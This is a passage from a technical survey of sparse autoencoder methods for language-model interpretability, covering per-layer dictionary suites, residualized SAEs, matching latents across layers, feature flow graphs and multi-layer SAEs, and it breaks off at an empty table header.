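With a suite, a researcher can inspect any layer without training a new dictionary, and can switch layers if the first choice turns out badly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used the Gemma Scope 2 suite to study how further training changes Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained copies of the model on four tasks and passed their activations through the suite's unchanged dictionaries at layers 7, 13 and 22.

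In the copy trained on logical inference, the raw activations changed little. Their cosine similarity with the original model's activations was 0.996 at layer 7, 0.992 at layer 13 and 0.960 at layer 22. The latent activations changed much more, with similarities of 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557 in the widest dictionaries. The change was greatest at layer 22 in all four tasks, but it did not always increase with depth, since training on mathematics changed layer 13 slightly less than layer 7.

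A dictionary at layer 7 alone would have shown a much smaller drop. But the size of the drop partly reflects the dictionaries, since each layer has its own and a small change can push a latent across its threshold, switching it on or off. Changes at layer 22 also include those carried forward from earlier layers.

A dictionary at every layer also lets researchers look for where a feature first appears. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model first represents that a text is a French contract. They could run the model on French contracts and other texts, then search each layer's residual-stream dictionary for a latent that is active only on the contracts. If the earliest such latent is at layer 9, they could check the dictionaries for layer 9's attention and MLP outputs to see which component produced the feature.

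This search can easily return a layer that is too late. The dictionary at layer 8 may have no latent for French contracts, especially if it has only 16,000 latents. Cross-layer superposition can also delay detection. If layer 8 supplies only part of the feature, a latent there may stay below its threshold, and the feature seems to appear at layer 9. The result is best read as the first layer where a dictionary finds the feature.

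Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at only four selected depths for steering and for finding latents linked to a behaviour, although the suite includes SAEs at every layer. For tracing circuits, the chains of features by which a model reaches an output, it recommends the transcoders at every layer. The team also says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it still expects the suite to be useful.

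### The same feature, again and again

Lindsey and colleagues use their hypothetical case of 13 latents to show how duplication affects a circuit. Suppose the five layers are 10 to 14, the two features present throughout are "French" and "legal text", and the MLPs at layers 12 and 13 combine them into "French legal text".

| Feature | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Latents |
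|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | 5 |
| Legal text | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | 5 |
| French legal text | | | Present | Present | Present | 3 |

The diagram of causes is cluttered too. Ten arrows only connect a feature to itself one layer later, four each for "French" and "legal text" and two for "French legal text". Another four show the actual computation, two at layer 12 and two at layer 13. An ideal description would need only two arrows, from "French" and "legal text" to "French legal text".

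There is good evidence that real suites contain many such duplicates. Lieberum and colleagues write that many of their 30 million latents probably overlap. McDougall and colleagues found duplicates when they tried to initialize a multi-layer dictionary with latents from several single-layer ones. They kept selecting latents from different layers for roughly the same concept, so they had to go through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, exclude the most similar latents in later layers.

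Duplicates make the total number of latents in a suite misleading. The 65,536-latent residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contain 1.7 million latents in total, but if the average feature lasted ten layers, they would describe only about 170,000 different features. Researchers can try to match the duplicates after training, but Lindsey and colleagues expect the randomness of SAE training to make matching difficult.

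Some repetition between dictionaries is useful, though, because a feature's direction can drift between layers, and a separate dictionary can learn the direction used at each layer. Repetition is most clearly wasteful when the later layer's activation can be predicted from the earlier layer's.

### Errors in several layers at once

A suite also lets researchers use many dictionaries together. To test whether a set of latents describes what the model does, they replace the activations at several layers with reconstructions and check whether the model still works. The first dictionary receives a normal activation, but every later one receives an activation altered by the earlier replacements, a kind of input it was not trained on.

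Replacing several layers at once can severely damage a model's predictions. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (May 2026) trained ordinary SAEs at selected layers of Gemma 2 9B and replaced four to seven layers together. Cross-entropy rose by 1.59 to 2.37, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to between 20% and 9% of its original value. He and colleagues report an increase of 0.162 from a single dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves 85% of the probability. The models and settings differ, so only the rough size of the gap is informative.

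Measuring each layer separately doesn't reveal the joint damage. Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction as

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}} ,$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the cross-entropy increase from replacing all the layers in the set $S$ and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ is the increase from replacing layer $\ell$ alone. Zero means that the separate effects add up. If errors fed on one another, the value would be positive.

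Replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with ordinary SAEs did much less harm than the sum of the harms from replacing each layer separately, especially with few active latents. This is probably because the dictionaries lose much of the same information, and the model can lose it only once. Errors still accumulated across the four layers.

### Training only on what is new

Residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs, are the method that Poduval and colleagues propose for both problems. They first predict each selected layer from the previous selected one, then train an SAE only on the part that the prediction misses. For consecutive selected layers $\ell_m$ and $\ell_{m+1}$, the prediction is affine, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector:

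$$h^{(\ell_{m+1})} \approx A_m h^{(\ell_m)} + c_m .$$

They fit $A_m$ and $c_m$ by regression on 500,000 tokens. The SAE's training target is the residual (a leftover, not to be confused with the residual stream):

$$r^{(\ell_{m+1})} = h^{(\ell_{m+1})} - \big(A_m h^{(\ell_m)} + c_m\big).$$

No selected layer comes before the first one, so its SAE trains on the activation minus its mean. In the French example, suppose the French feature has strength 2 at layers 6 and 12, and the legal feature first appears at layer 12 with strength 1. A good map from layer 6 predicts the French part at layer 12, so the residual there contains only the legal part and the SAE needs no latent for French. If the model has rotated the French direction between the two layers, the matrix can account for that too.

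Poduval and colleagues scale each residual to a standard size and train a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. To recover the full activation, they add the SAE's output to the prediction, starting from the previous layer's reconstruction:

$$\hat{h}^{(\ell_{m+1})} = A_m \hat{h}^{(\ell_m)} + c_m + \hat{r}^{(\ell_{m+1})} .$$

When ReSAEs replace the activations at several layers in one run, each subtracts the prediction from the altered activation that reaches its layer. Suppose the reconstruction at layer 6 gives French a strength of 1.8 instead of 2, and the layers in between pass it on unchanged. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 has to encode those 1.8 units again and may lose some more. A ReSAE predicts 1.8, so it has nothing left to encode and writes back 1.8. The error from layer 6 remains, but the dictionary at layer 12 doesn't add to it.

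They compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same width and sparsity. On Pythia-1.4B they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 40 to 320 active latents per layer. On Gemma 2 9B they used 160 active latents and three sets of layers between 2 and 26, spaced four, six or eight layers apart.

ReSAEs reconstructed the activations less well than ordinary SAEs because their training target left out the easily predictable part. On Pythia, they explained 78% to 86% of the variance, against 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Their decoder directions were modestly less redundant. With 80 active latents, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour was 0.189, against 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

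The model still worked better on the ReSAE reconstructions. On Gemma 2 9B, replacing all the selected layers raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09, about half the increase with ordinary SAEs at each spacing. But the probability of the correct token fell to between 48% and 34% of its original value.

On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, while ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320. With 80 or more active latents, overinteraction was much closer to zero for ReSAEs, which makes the joint damage easier to predict from separate tests.

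Poduval and colleagues also ran a version in which every SAE receives the activation from an unaltered run of the model. The increase for ReSAEs on Gemma was then only 0.026 to 0.058, less than a tenth of the increase when earlier replacements affect later ones. Most of the increase therefore comes from SAEs receiving activations that earlier replacements have changed.

These comparisons favour ReSAEs in one respect, because a ReSAE can use more latents to reconstruct later layers. At the last of seven selected layers, an ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation from about 160 latents. The ReSAE reconstruction also includes the outputs of the six earlier dictionaries, carried forward by the affine maps, so it can draw on about 1,120. Both methods use the same total number of latents across the seven layers. A comparison with a denser ordinary SAE at the last layer would show how much of the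 gain comes from the extra latents.

Tests of individual latents gave mixed results:

- **Detecting concepts.** On Gemma with layers four apart, a probe that used the single best latent reached 84.0% accuracy with ReSAEs and 78.6% with ordinary SAEs. With five latents, the figures were 90.1% and 86.5%.
- **Removing one concept without disturbing others.** ReSAEs scored 0.252 against 0.220 when Poduval and colleagues removed latents at every selected layer. With one budget for all the layers together, the two were about equal.
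- **Removing a misleading cue.** The aim here is to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property while keeping what it needs. Ordinary SAEs won all eight comparisons on Pythia, and ReSAEs often scored below zero.

Poduval and colleagues conclude from the last test that removing ReSAE latents can also destroy information that the model needs. They recommend ReSAEs as a default for replacing several layers, but not as better dictionaries for every purpose.

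The ReSAE experiments covered only two models, and the selected layers were at least four apart, so it's unclear how a suite with a ReSAE at every layer would behave. The affine maps explain more of the variance when the layers are closer together, which would leave less for each SAE to learn. An affine map also can't remove what is predictable only nonlinearly, but a stronger predictor might remove things that a researcher wants to see.

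ReSAEs also lose some of the convenience of a suite. An ordinary dictionary at layer 18 describes as much of the activation there as it can, while the ReSAE dictionary describes only the part that can't be predicted from the previous selected layer. A researcher who wants the full list of features at layer 18 therefore has to combine the ReSAE dictionary with all the earlier ones.

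## Matching latents between dictionaries of different layers

A per-layer suite does not link the latents in one dictionary to those in the next. A researcher who finds a latent for French text at layer 10 has to search layer 11's dictionary for a counterpart and decide whether the best candidate represents the same feature. They can compare the latents' decoder directions, compare their activations on the same tokens, or match all the latents in the two dictionaries one to one.

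### Three ways to compare latents

Decoder directions are the cheapest to compare, because they are part of the dictionaries' weights and the language model doesn't have to process any text. Let $a_i$ be the direction of latent $i$ at layer 10 and $b_j$ the direction of latent $j$ at layer 11. Their cosine similarity is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert b_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual rule is to take the latent $j$ most similar to $i$ and accept the match if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Several latents at layer 10 can have the same best match at layer 11, so the rule allows for features that merge.

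Comparing activations takes more compute, because the model has to process millions of tokens. If $u_i(t)$ and $v_j(t)$ are the two latents' activations on token $t$, their Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (u_i(t)-\bar u_i)(v_j(t)-\bar v_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_i(t)-\bar u_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_j(t)-\bar v_j)^2}} .$$

The correlation between two latents equals 1 when their activations rise and fall exactly together. Two different features that nearly always occur in the same texts will also have a high correlation.

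Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, also use three simpler measures, which depend only on whether each latent is active. If $A$ is the set of tokens that activate the earlier latent and $B$ the set that activate the later one, then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}.$$

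Necessity and sufficiency help when a latent splits. Suppose the French latent is active at equal strength on 1,000 tokens, and layer 11 has one latent for Canadian French and another for all other French, each active on 500 of those tokens. Each has a necessity of 1, a sufficiency and Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 with the original latent. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.95 for a match would wrongly conclude that the French feature had disappeared by layer 11.

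One-to-one assignment chooses all the pairs together. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of layer 11's latents that brings the two sets of directions closest to each other:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} .$$

The two forms are equivalent because reordering the latents doesn't change the sum of their squared lengths, so only the dot products are left to maximize. This is a standard problem with efficient solvers. Every latent must get a partner, even one whose feature has vanished, so a bad match shows up only as a large distance.

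### When a direction drifts

Suppose layer 11 rotates the plane in which the model encodes French and legal text, without changing the strength of either feature. The four tokens in this example come from a French text, a legal text, a French legal text and a text that is neither.

| Latent | Direction at layer 10 | Direction at layer 11 | Activations on the four tokens, at both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
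| French | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0, 2, 1, 0 |

The two French latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while the French latent at layer 10 and the legal latent at layer 11 have a similarity of 0.8. Cosine matching therefore pairs French with legal text, and a threshold of 0.7 doesn't prevent the mistake. Matching by activation correlation pairs the latents correctly, since the correlation is 1 between the two French latents and −0.45 between the French and legal latents.

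One-to-one assignment also succeeds here, because the correct pairing has a total similarity of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the crossed pairing has 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But with thousands of latents, a wrong match would rarely lower the similarity of the other matches this much, so assignment could fail as well.

A rotation of 53 degrees in one layer is an exaggeration, but small rotations can add up over many layers. Researchers therefore often match neighbouring layers and chain the results. Balcells and colleagues name this drift as a weakness of cosine similarity, which they dropped after unpromising early results. A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction at every layer, so researchers can measure drift directly.

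### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, applied one-to-one assignment to Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,000 latents each. They call the method SAE Match.

The decoder directions in these dictionaries all have about the same length, so the growth of activation vectors with depth appears in the JumpReLU thresholds. Balagansky and colleagues therefore use a step they call folding, which multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and divides the encoder weights by the same number to keep the dictionary's output unchanged. A folded direction is the smallest vector that the latent can add to a reconstruction, so distances between folded directions reflect the scale of the activations.

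A language model checked the matches by comparing the automatically written descriptions of paired latents and labeling each pair as the same, possibly the same, or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 of these judgments, on 100 chains of latents through 16 layers. Folding improved the labels, and the language model more often judged pairs with small distances to be the same.

Almost no pairs were judged the same in the earliest layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in L0 between neighbouring dictionaries, which are large at the start of the model, where L0 is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. The fit between layers improved when they chose dictionaries with more similar L0. But L0 can't be the whole explanation, since it stays between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, where the matches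 were still poor. They also suggest that early latents may each respond to several unrelated things, which makes their descriptions hard to compare.

Latents matched forward from layers 10, 12 and 20 gradually became less similar in meaning to the starting latents, but the similarity remained substantial for about five layers. Matching distant layers directly was more reliable than chaining matches between neighbouring layers, because errors accumulate along the chain.

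They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, replaced each latent with its match at the next layer, decoded with that layer's dictionary, and ran the rest of the model on the result. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. However, using the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in those layers and better in the early ones. The small effect in later layers may therefore show only that the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next.

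The later paper on feature flow, which shares two authors with this one, compared matching rules between layers 14 and 15. Picking the most similar direction for each latent predicted the later layer's activations better than one-to-one assignment. Folding helped to scale the predicted activations but barely changed which pairs the one-to-one assignment chose. Balagansky and colleagues had already acknowledged that some latents have no one-to-one match.

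### Comparing activations in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues studied GPT-2 small using an existing suite of sparse autoencoders with 24,576 latents per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. They needed a large sample because most latents are rarely active. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs were active together on at most ten tokens.

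An experimenter chose the threshold by judging whether randomly chosen pairs of latents had equivalent descriptions, narrowing the range to a correlation of about 0.95. A latent counts as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is above that threshold, and as having disappeared otherwise. More than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers.

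Some of the matches are convincing. One chain of latents for the word "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. The measures also show some simple combinations. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 is almost never active unless two latents at layer 1 are also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian names.

The high share of disappearances depends heavily on the threshold, since a latent that splits in two has a correlation well below 0.95 with either part. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next dictionary's reconstruction error, where they would remain if the dictionary had failed to capture them. They found no sign of these features, and suggest that they may have split or merged.

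Correlation between two latents doesn't show that the earlier one causes the later one to activate. To test this, researchers switched off the earlier latents in sampled pairs and measured the change in their later partners. The average effect was larger for more similar pairs on all four similarity measures, but they treat these measures as only weak indicators of a causal link. Switching off one latent at a time also misses cases in which a second latent would activate the partner anyway.

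### Feature flow

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) returned to cosine similarity and extended it to the components of a layer. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find its highest similarity to any latent in each of three other dictionaries: those for the previous residual stream ($s^{(R)}$), the layer's MLP output ($s^{(M)}$) and its attention output ($s^{(A)}$).

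| Similarity to the previous residual stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Present before, then modified by this layer |
| Low | High | Created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity gives no explanation |

The cutoff between high and low similarity differs by layer, and the classes can be hard to tell apart. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent about datasets and measurements, and 0.30 to a latent in the previous residual stream about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues describe it as an existing feature that the MLP modified, but 0.30 could just as well count as low, which would make the feature new.

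Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow graph of a latent's likely ancestors and descendants. Laptev and colleagues built such graphs with Gemma Scope and checked whether a latent's matched ancestors were active on the same tokens. The largest group of active latents had no active match. Inherited latents became more common in the last third of the model, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. Few latents traced back to attention in Gemma, but attention dominated when they used Llama Scope. They suspect the difference comes from the Gemma attention dictionaries, which they trained themselves, so a latent's apparent origin may depend on dictionary quality.

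They tested for causation by removing an active latent's matched ancestor from the activation and checking whether the latent switched off. Removing the most similar ancestor worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. Latents with ancestors in both the residual stream and a layer's output usually stayed on until all of those ancestors were removed, and many stayed on even then, so the graphs miss some causes.

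They also used flow graphs to find more latents to steer. To suppress talk of scientific concepts, they started with ten hand-picked latents, added related ones from the graphs, and reduced them across several layers. This worked better than changing only the original ten and was less sensitive to the exact steering strength. But they tested it on a single prompt, about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and used a language model to score the results. When they promoted a topic instead, steering at several layers strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

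Cosine similarity between decoder directions is weaker evidence that one latent causes another than that a latent persists across layers. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent after layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP output together predict a target latent after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 combinations with strong effects, the target's cosine similarity to both sources was below 0.7, so a search using that cutoff would have missed them. A cutoff of 0.4 would have missed 62.1%. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the 0.7 cutoff missed 53.6%.

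When a layer computes "French legal text" from "French" and "legal text", we shouldn't expect the result to point in the same direction as either source. But removing the MLP latent had a strong effect in 70.2% of the combinations where its direction closely matched the target's, compared with 14.5% of all combinations. Researchers can therefore put some trust in a close match, but a missing match doesn't prove that two latents are unrelated.

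### Two dictionaries of the same layer

All these studies compare separately trained dictionaries, which differ even when they are trained on the same layer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

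On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Of the latents, 52.2% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and 9.8% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. So even if a model carried every feature unchanged from one layer to the next, roughly a quarter of the latents in a dictionary like this would have no match in the next layer's dictionary.

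A study of persistence needs a baseline, because even two dictionaries trained on the same layer don't match completely. The researcher trains a second dictionary on layer 10 from a different random start, matches it to the original, and compares that match rate with the rate between layers 10 and 11. If 75% of latents match within the layer and 60% match across layers, the rate across layers is 80% of the best that could be expected. In that case 40% of latents have no match at layer 11, but 25 of those 40 percentage points would be unmatched even if the model had changed nothing, so only 15 are left to explain. Balcells and colleagues did not correct their figure of more than half in this way, and the same correction can't simply be applied to it, because they matched activations with a much stricter threshold.

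The baseline also has to come from the right layer. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a broader comparison with the same width, in which the figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ slightly from those of the main experiment:

| Model | Layer | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3% | 4.2% |
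| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68.1% | 0.5% |

Instability in early layers would make features seem to appear and disappear more often there. But in Gemma, unstable latents are far too rare at layer 7 to explain why SAE Match found almost no matches with the same meaning. More training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens in the main GPT-2 setup.

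Unstable latents are individually less important than stable ones. They are active less than half as often, many respond to fragments of words, and removing four times as many of them did less harm to the model's predictions. As a group, however, they span nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, and the dictionaries divide that region differently. An unmatched latent at layer 10 may therefore correspond to several latents at layer 11 that together cover the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents are much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer, so studies that keep only matched latents mostly describe the reproducible part of the dictionary.

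Descriptions are a poor substitute for this control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The latents rarely reappeared, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Similar descriptions may therefore be weaker evidence that two latents represent the same feature than they appear.

Even a close match doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by switching off latents in dictionaries trained from different random starts on the vision model DINOv2. The number of matched pairs that passed varied widely across three settings (54, 230 and 356 of 512), while none of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed. At layer 6, 208 of 512 strong matches failed.

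### Training latents to predict the next layer

Instead of matching latents after training, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, make the link between layers part of the training. Each layer still has its own dictionary, but its decoder predicts the next layer's activation instead of rebuilding its own. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, then, leaving out the offsets,

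$$z_\ell = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell), \qquad \hat h_{\ell+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell, \qquad \hat z_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell+1} \hat h_{\ell+1}).$$

Training has two phases. Initially, every dictionary learns to predict the next layer's activation with 64 active latents. The dictionaries then train again one at a time, from the last layer back to the first, with only 32 active latents. The last one learns to preserve the model's output, and each earlier one minimizes

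$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \lVert \hat z_{\ell+1} - z_{\ell+1} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z_{\ell+1}$ are the latents that the next dictionary computes from the real activation. The next dictionary stays fixed during this step, so the earlier one has to adapt to it.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. To measure how concentrated the links are, they multiplied each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder and calculated the share of a latent's total weight that went to its five strongest successors. They also tested how well one layer's encoder values, before the TopK step, predict the next layer's ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect). The last column in the table below is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the dictionary's prediction or reconstruction (zero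 if they are identical).

| Method, on GPT-2 Large | Weight on the top five successors | $R^2$ between layers | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| SAE trained to preserve the model's output | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.049 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 |
| One encoder shared by all layers | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 |

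Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger links are partly a direct result of the training, but two controls rule out simpler explanations. Predicting that the next layer's activation equals the current one gave an average $R^2$ of 0.323 over the eight models, against 0.587 for the new method, so the similarity of neighbouring layers accounts for only part of the result. When they used the next layer's activation as the target in both phases on GPT-2 Large, with the same training schedule, the top five successors held only 0.314 of the weight. The sparse target raised the fraction of variance unexplained only from 0.137 to 0.142.

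They consider steering better independent evidence. They steered towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, adjusting the steering strength so that every method changed the output distribution by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

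The links can also be used to follow individual latents. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while one for speech split into a latent for what someone said and another for who said it. Across 20 such chains, the strongest successor held 24% to 28% of the weight at each step, compared with 15% to 17% for SAEs trained to preserve the output. In both cases, most of the weight went to other latents.

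A small test of meaning also supports this. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair expressed the same concept. It found a match in 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% of the pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the output, and 2% of random pairs. Some of the 28% of sparse-to-sparse pairs that didn't match may reflect real changes of meaning, since a latent can predict the next layer's latents without representing the same concept.

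The variant with one encoder for all layers had the weakest links and preserved the output worst on average, even though each of its latents has the same index at every layer. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a single encoder has to compromise between layers with different requirements.

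## One dictionary trained on every layer

A multi-layer SAE (MLSAE), introduced by Lawson and colleagues in 2024, uses one encoder, one decoder and one set of offsets for every layer of the model. Each latent has the same decoder direction at every layer, so latents don't need to be matched after training. An MLSAE shares more across layers than the single-encoder design that Kaneko and colleagues tested, which had the weakest links between layers of the designs they compared. In 2021, Yun and colleagues had fitted one sparse dictionary to several layers of the residual stream, but with an iterative solver instead of an autoencoder.

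Lawson and colleagues looked for features that persist across layers. If the residual stream keeps what each layer adds, a latent that switches on at one layer should stay on at later ones. In most cases it didn't, and the reason is still unclear.

### Each layer's vector as its own example

When a 12-layer model processes a token, it produces one residual stream vector after each layer. A single-layer SAE trains on one of these vectors, while a multi-layer SAE trains on all twelve as separate examples. The multi-layer SAE's input doesn't include the layer number or indicate that the twelve vectors came from the same token. With $n_T$ tokens and $n_L$ layers, the training set contains $n_T n_L$ vectors, each with the same dimension as the residual stream.

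In other respects, a multi-layer SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE. By default, its dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions (32,768 for Pythia-70m), and 32 latents are active per vector. Each layer contributes one vector per token, so a token in a 12-layer model can activate from 32 to 384 different latents. The minimum occurs when the same latents are active at every layer, and the maximum when no latent is active at more than one.

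Because activation vectors get longer with depth, Lawson and colleagues standardise them to zero mean and unit variance before encoding, and use the fraction of variance unexplained as the main part of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \frac{1}{32}\,\mathrm{AuxK} .$$

AuxK, a loss term from Gao and colleagues, trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. It still uses plain squared error, so it depends on the length of the vectors. In the widest dictionaries for Pythia-70m, more latents died and the error at the last layer rose. Lawson and colleagues attribute both results to this dependence.

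Each dictionary was trained on a billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. A single run of the language model produces the vectors for all layers, so every batch contains the same number of vectors from each layer.

### Why not join the layers into one vector

An obvious alternative is to join a token's vectors end to end. For Pythia-160m, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, the SAE would read one vector of 9,216 numbers per token. Lawson and colleagues started with this approach and gave it up for these reasons:

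- One set of latent activations would describe all layers at once, so they could not plot how a latent's activation changes with depth, which was the purpose of the project.
- Computing the latents would require the activations from every layer, which makes it harder to measure the error at one layer.
- Attention changes what a token's vector contains. Early layers probably encode mostly the token and its position, while later ones may encode complex properties of the surrounding text, and they doubted that one set of latents should cover both.

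*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* acknowledges that concatenating the activation vectors from different layers might be better for handling cross-layer superposition. Crosscoders do this, and they treat a latent as the same at every layer because it has a single activation, even if its direction changes between layers. In a multi-layer SAE, a latent keeps the same direction at every layer, but its activation can change.

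A single dictionary trained on every layer can handle some cases of cross-layer superposition. If layer 5 adds 1.2 units of the French direction and layer 6 adds another 0.8, a multi-layer SAE can represent this as one French latent whose activation grows from 1.2 to 2.0. This works only if the later layer writes in the same direction.

### How well it reconstructs

The table gives results for the default settings. The cross-entropy increase comes from replacing the activations at one layer at a time. The last column converts this increase into the share of the correct token's probability that remains, as a geometric mean.

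| Model | Layers | FVU | Cross-entropy increase | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 0.097 | 0.565 | 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 0.106 | 0.432 | 65% |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 0.081 | 0.414 | 66% |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 0.095 | 0.404 | 67% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 61% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.093 | 0.759 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.210 | 1.483 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.299 | 0.347 | 71% |

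Quality hardly changes across the Pythia models, although the largest has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. It varies much more across model families. The dictionary for Llama 3.2 3B has the highest reconstruction error but harms predictions the least. The one for Gemma 2 2B, a model of similar size, has a lower error but harms predictions by far the most, even though Lawson and colleagues trained it on about 2.5 billion tokens instead of one billion because it was improving slowly.

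These figures are hard to compare with published results for single-layer SAEs. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that normalised errors are not directly comparable between SAEs with different inputs, and that activations from several layers are more varied and so harder to reconstruct. A fair test uses the same activations for single-layer and multi-layer SAEs. Lawson and colleagues ran this test on Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, using single-layer SAEs that matched the multi-layer SAE in width and sparsity. They also tested every single-layer SAE on the other layers.

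For Pythia-70m, the fraction of variance unexplained was:

| Trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.067 | 0.380 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.676 |
| Layer 1 | 0.296 | 0.101 | 0.473 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| Layer 2 | 0.653 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.609 |
| Layer 3 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.338 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| Layer 4 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
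| All layers | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

The cross-entropy increase was:

| Trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
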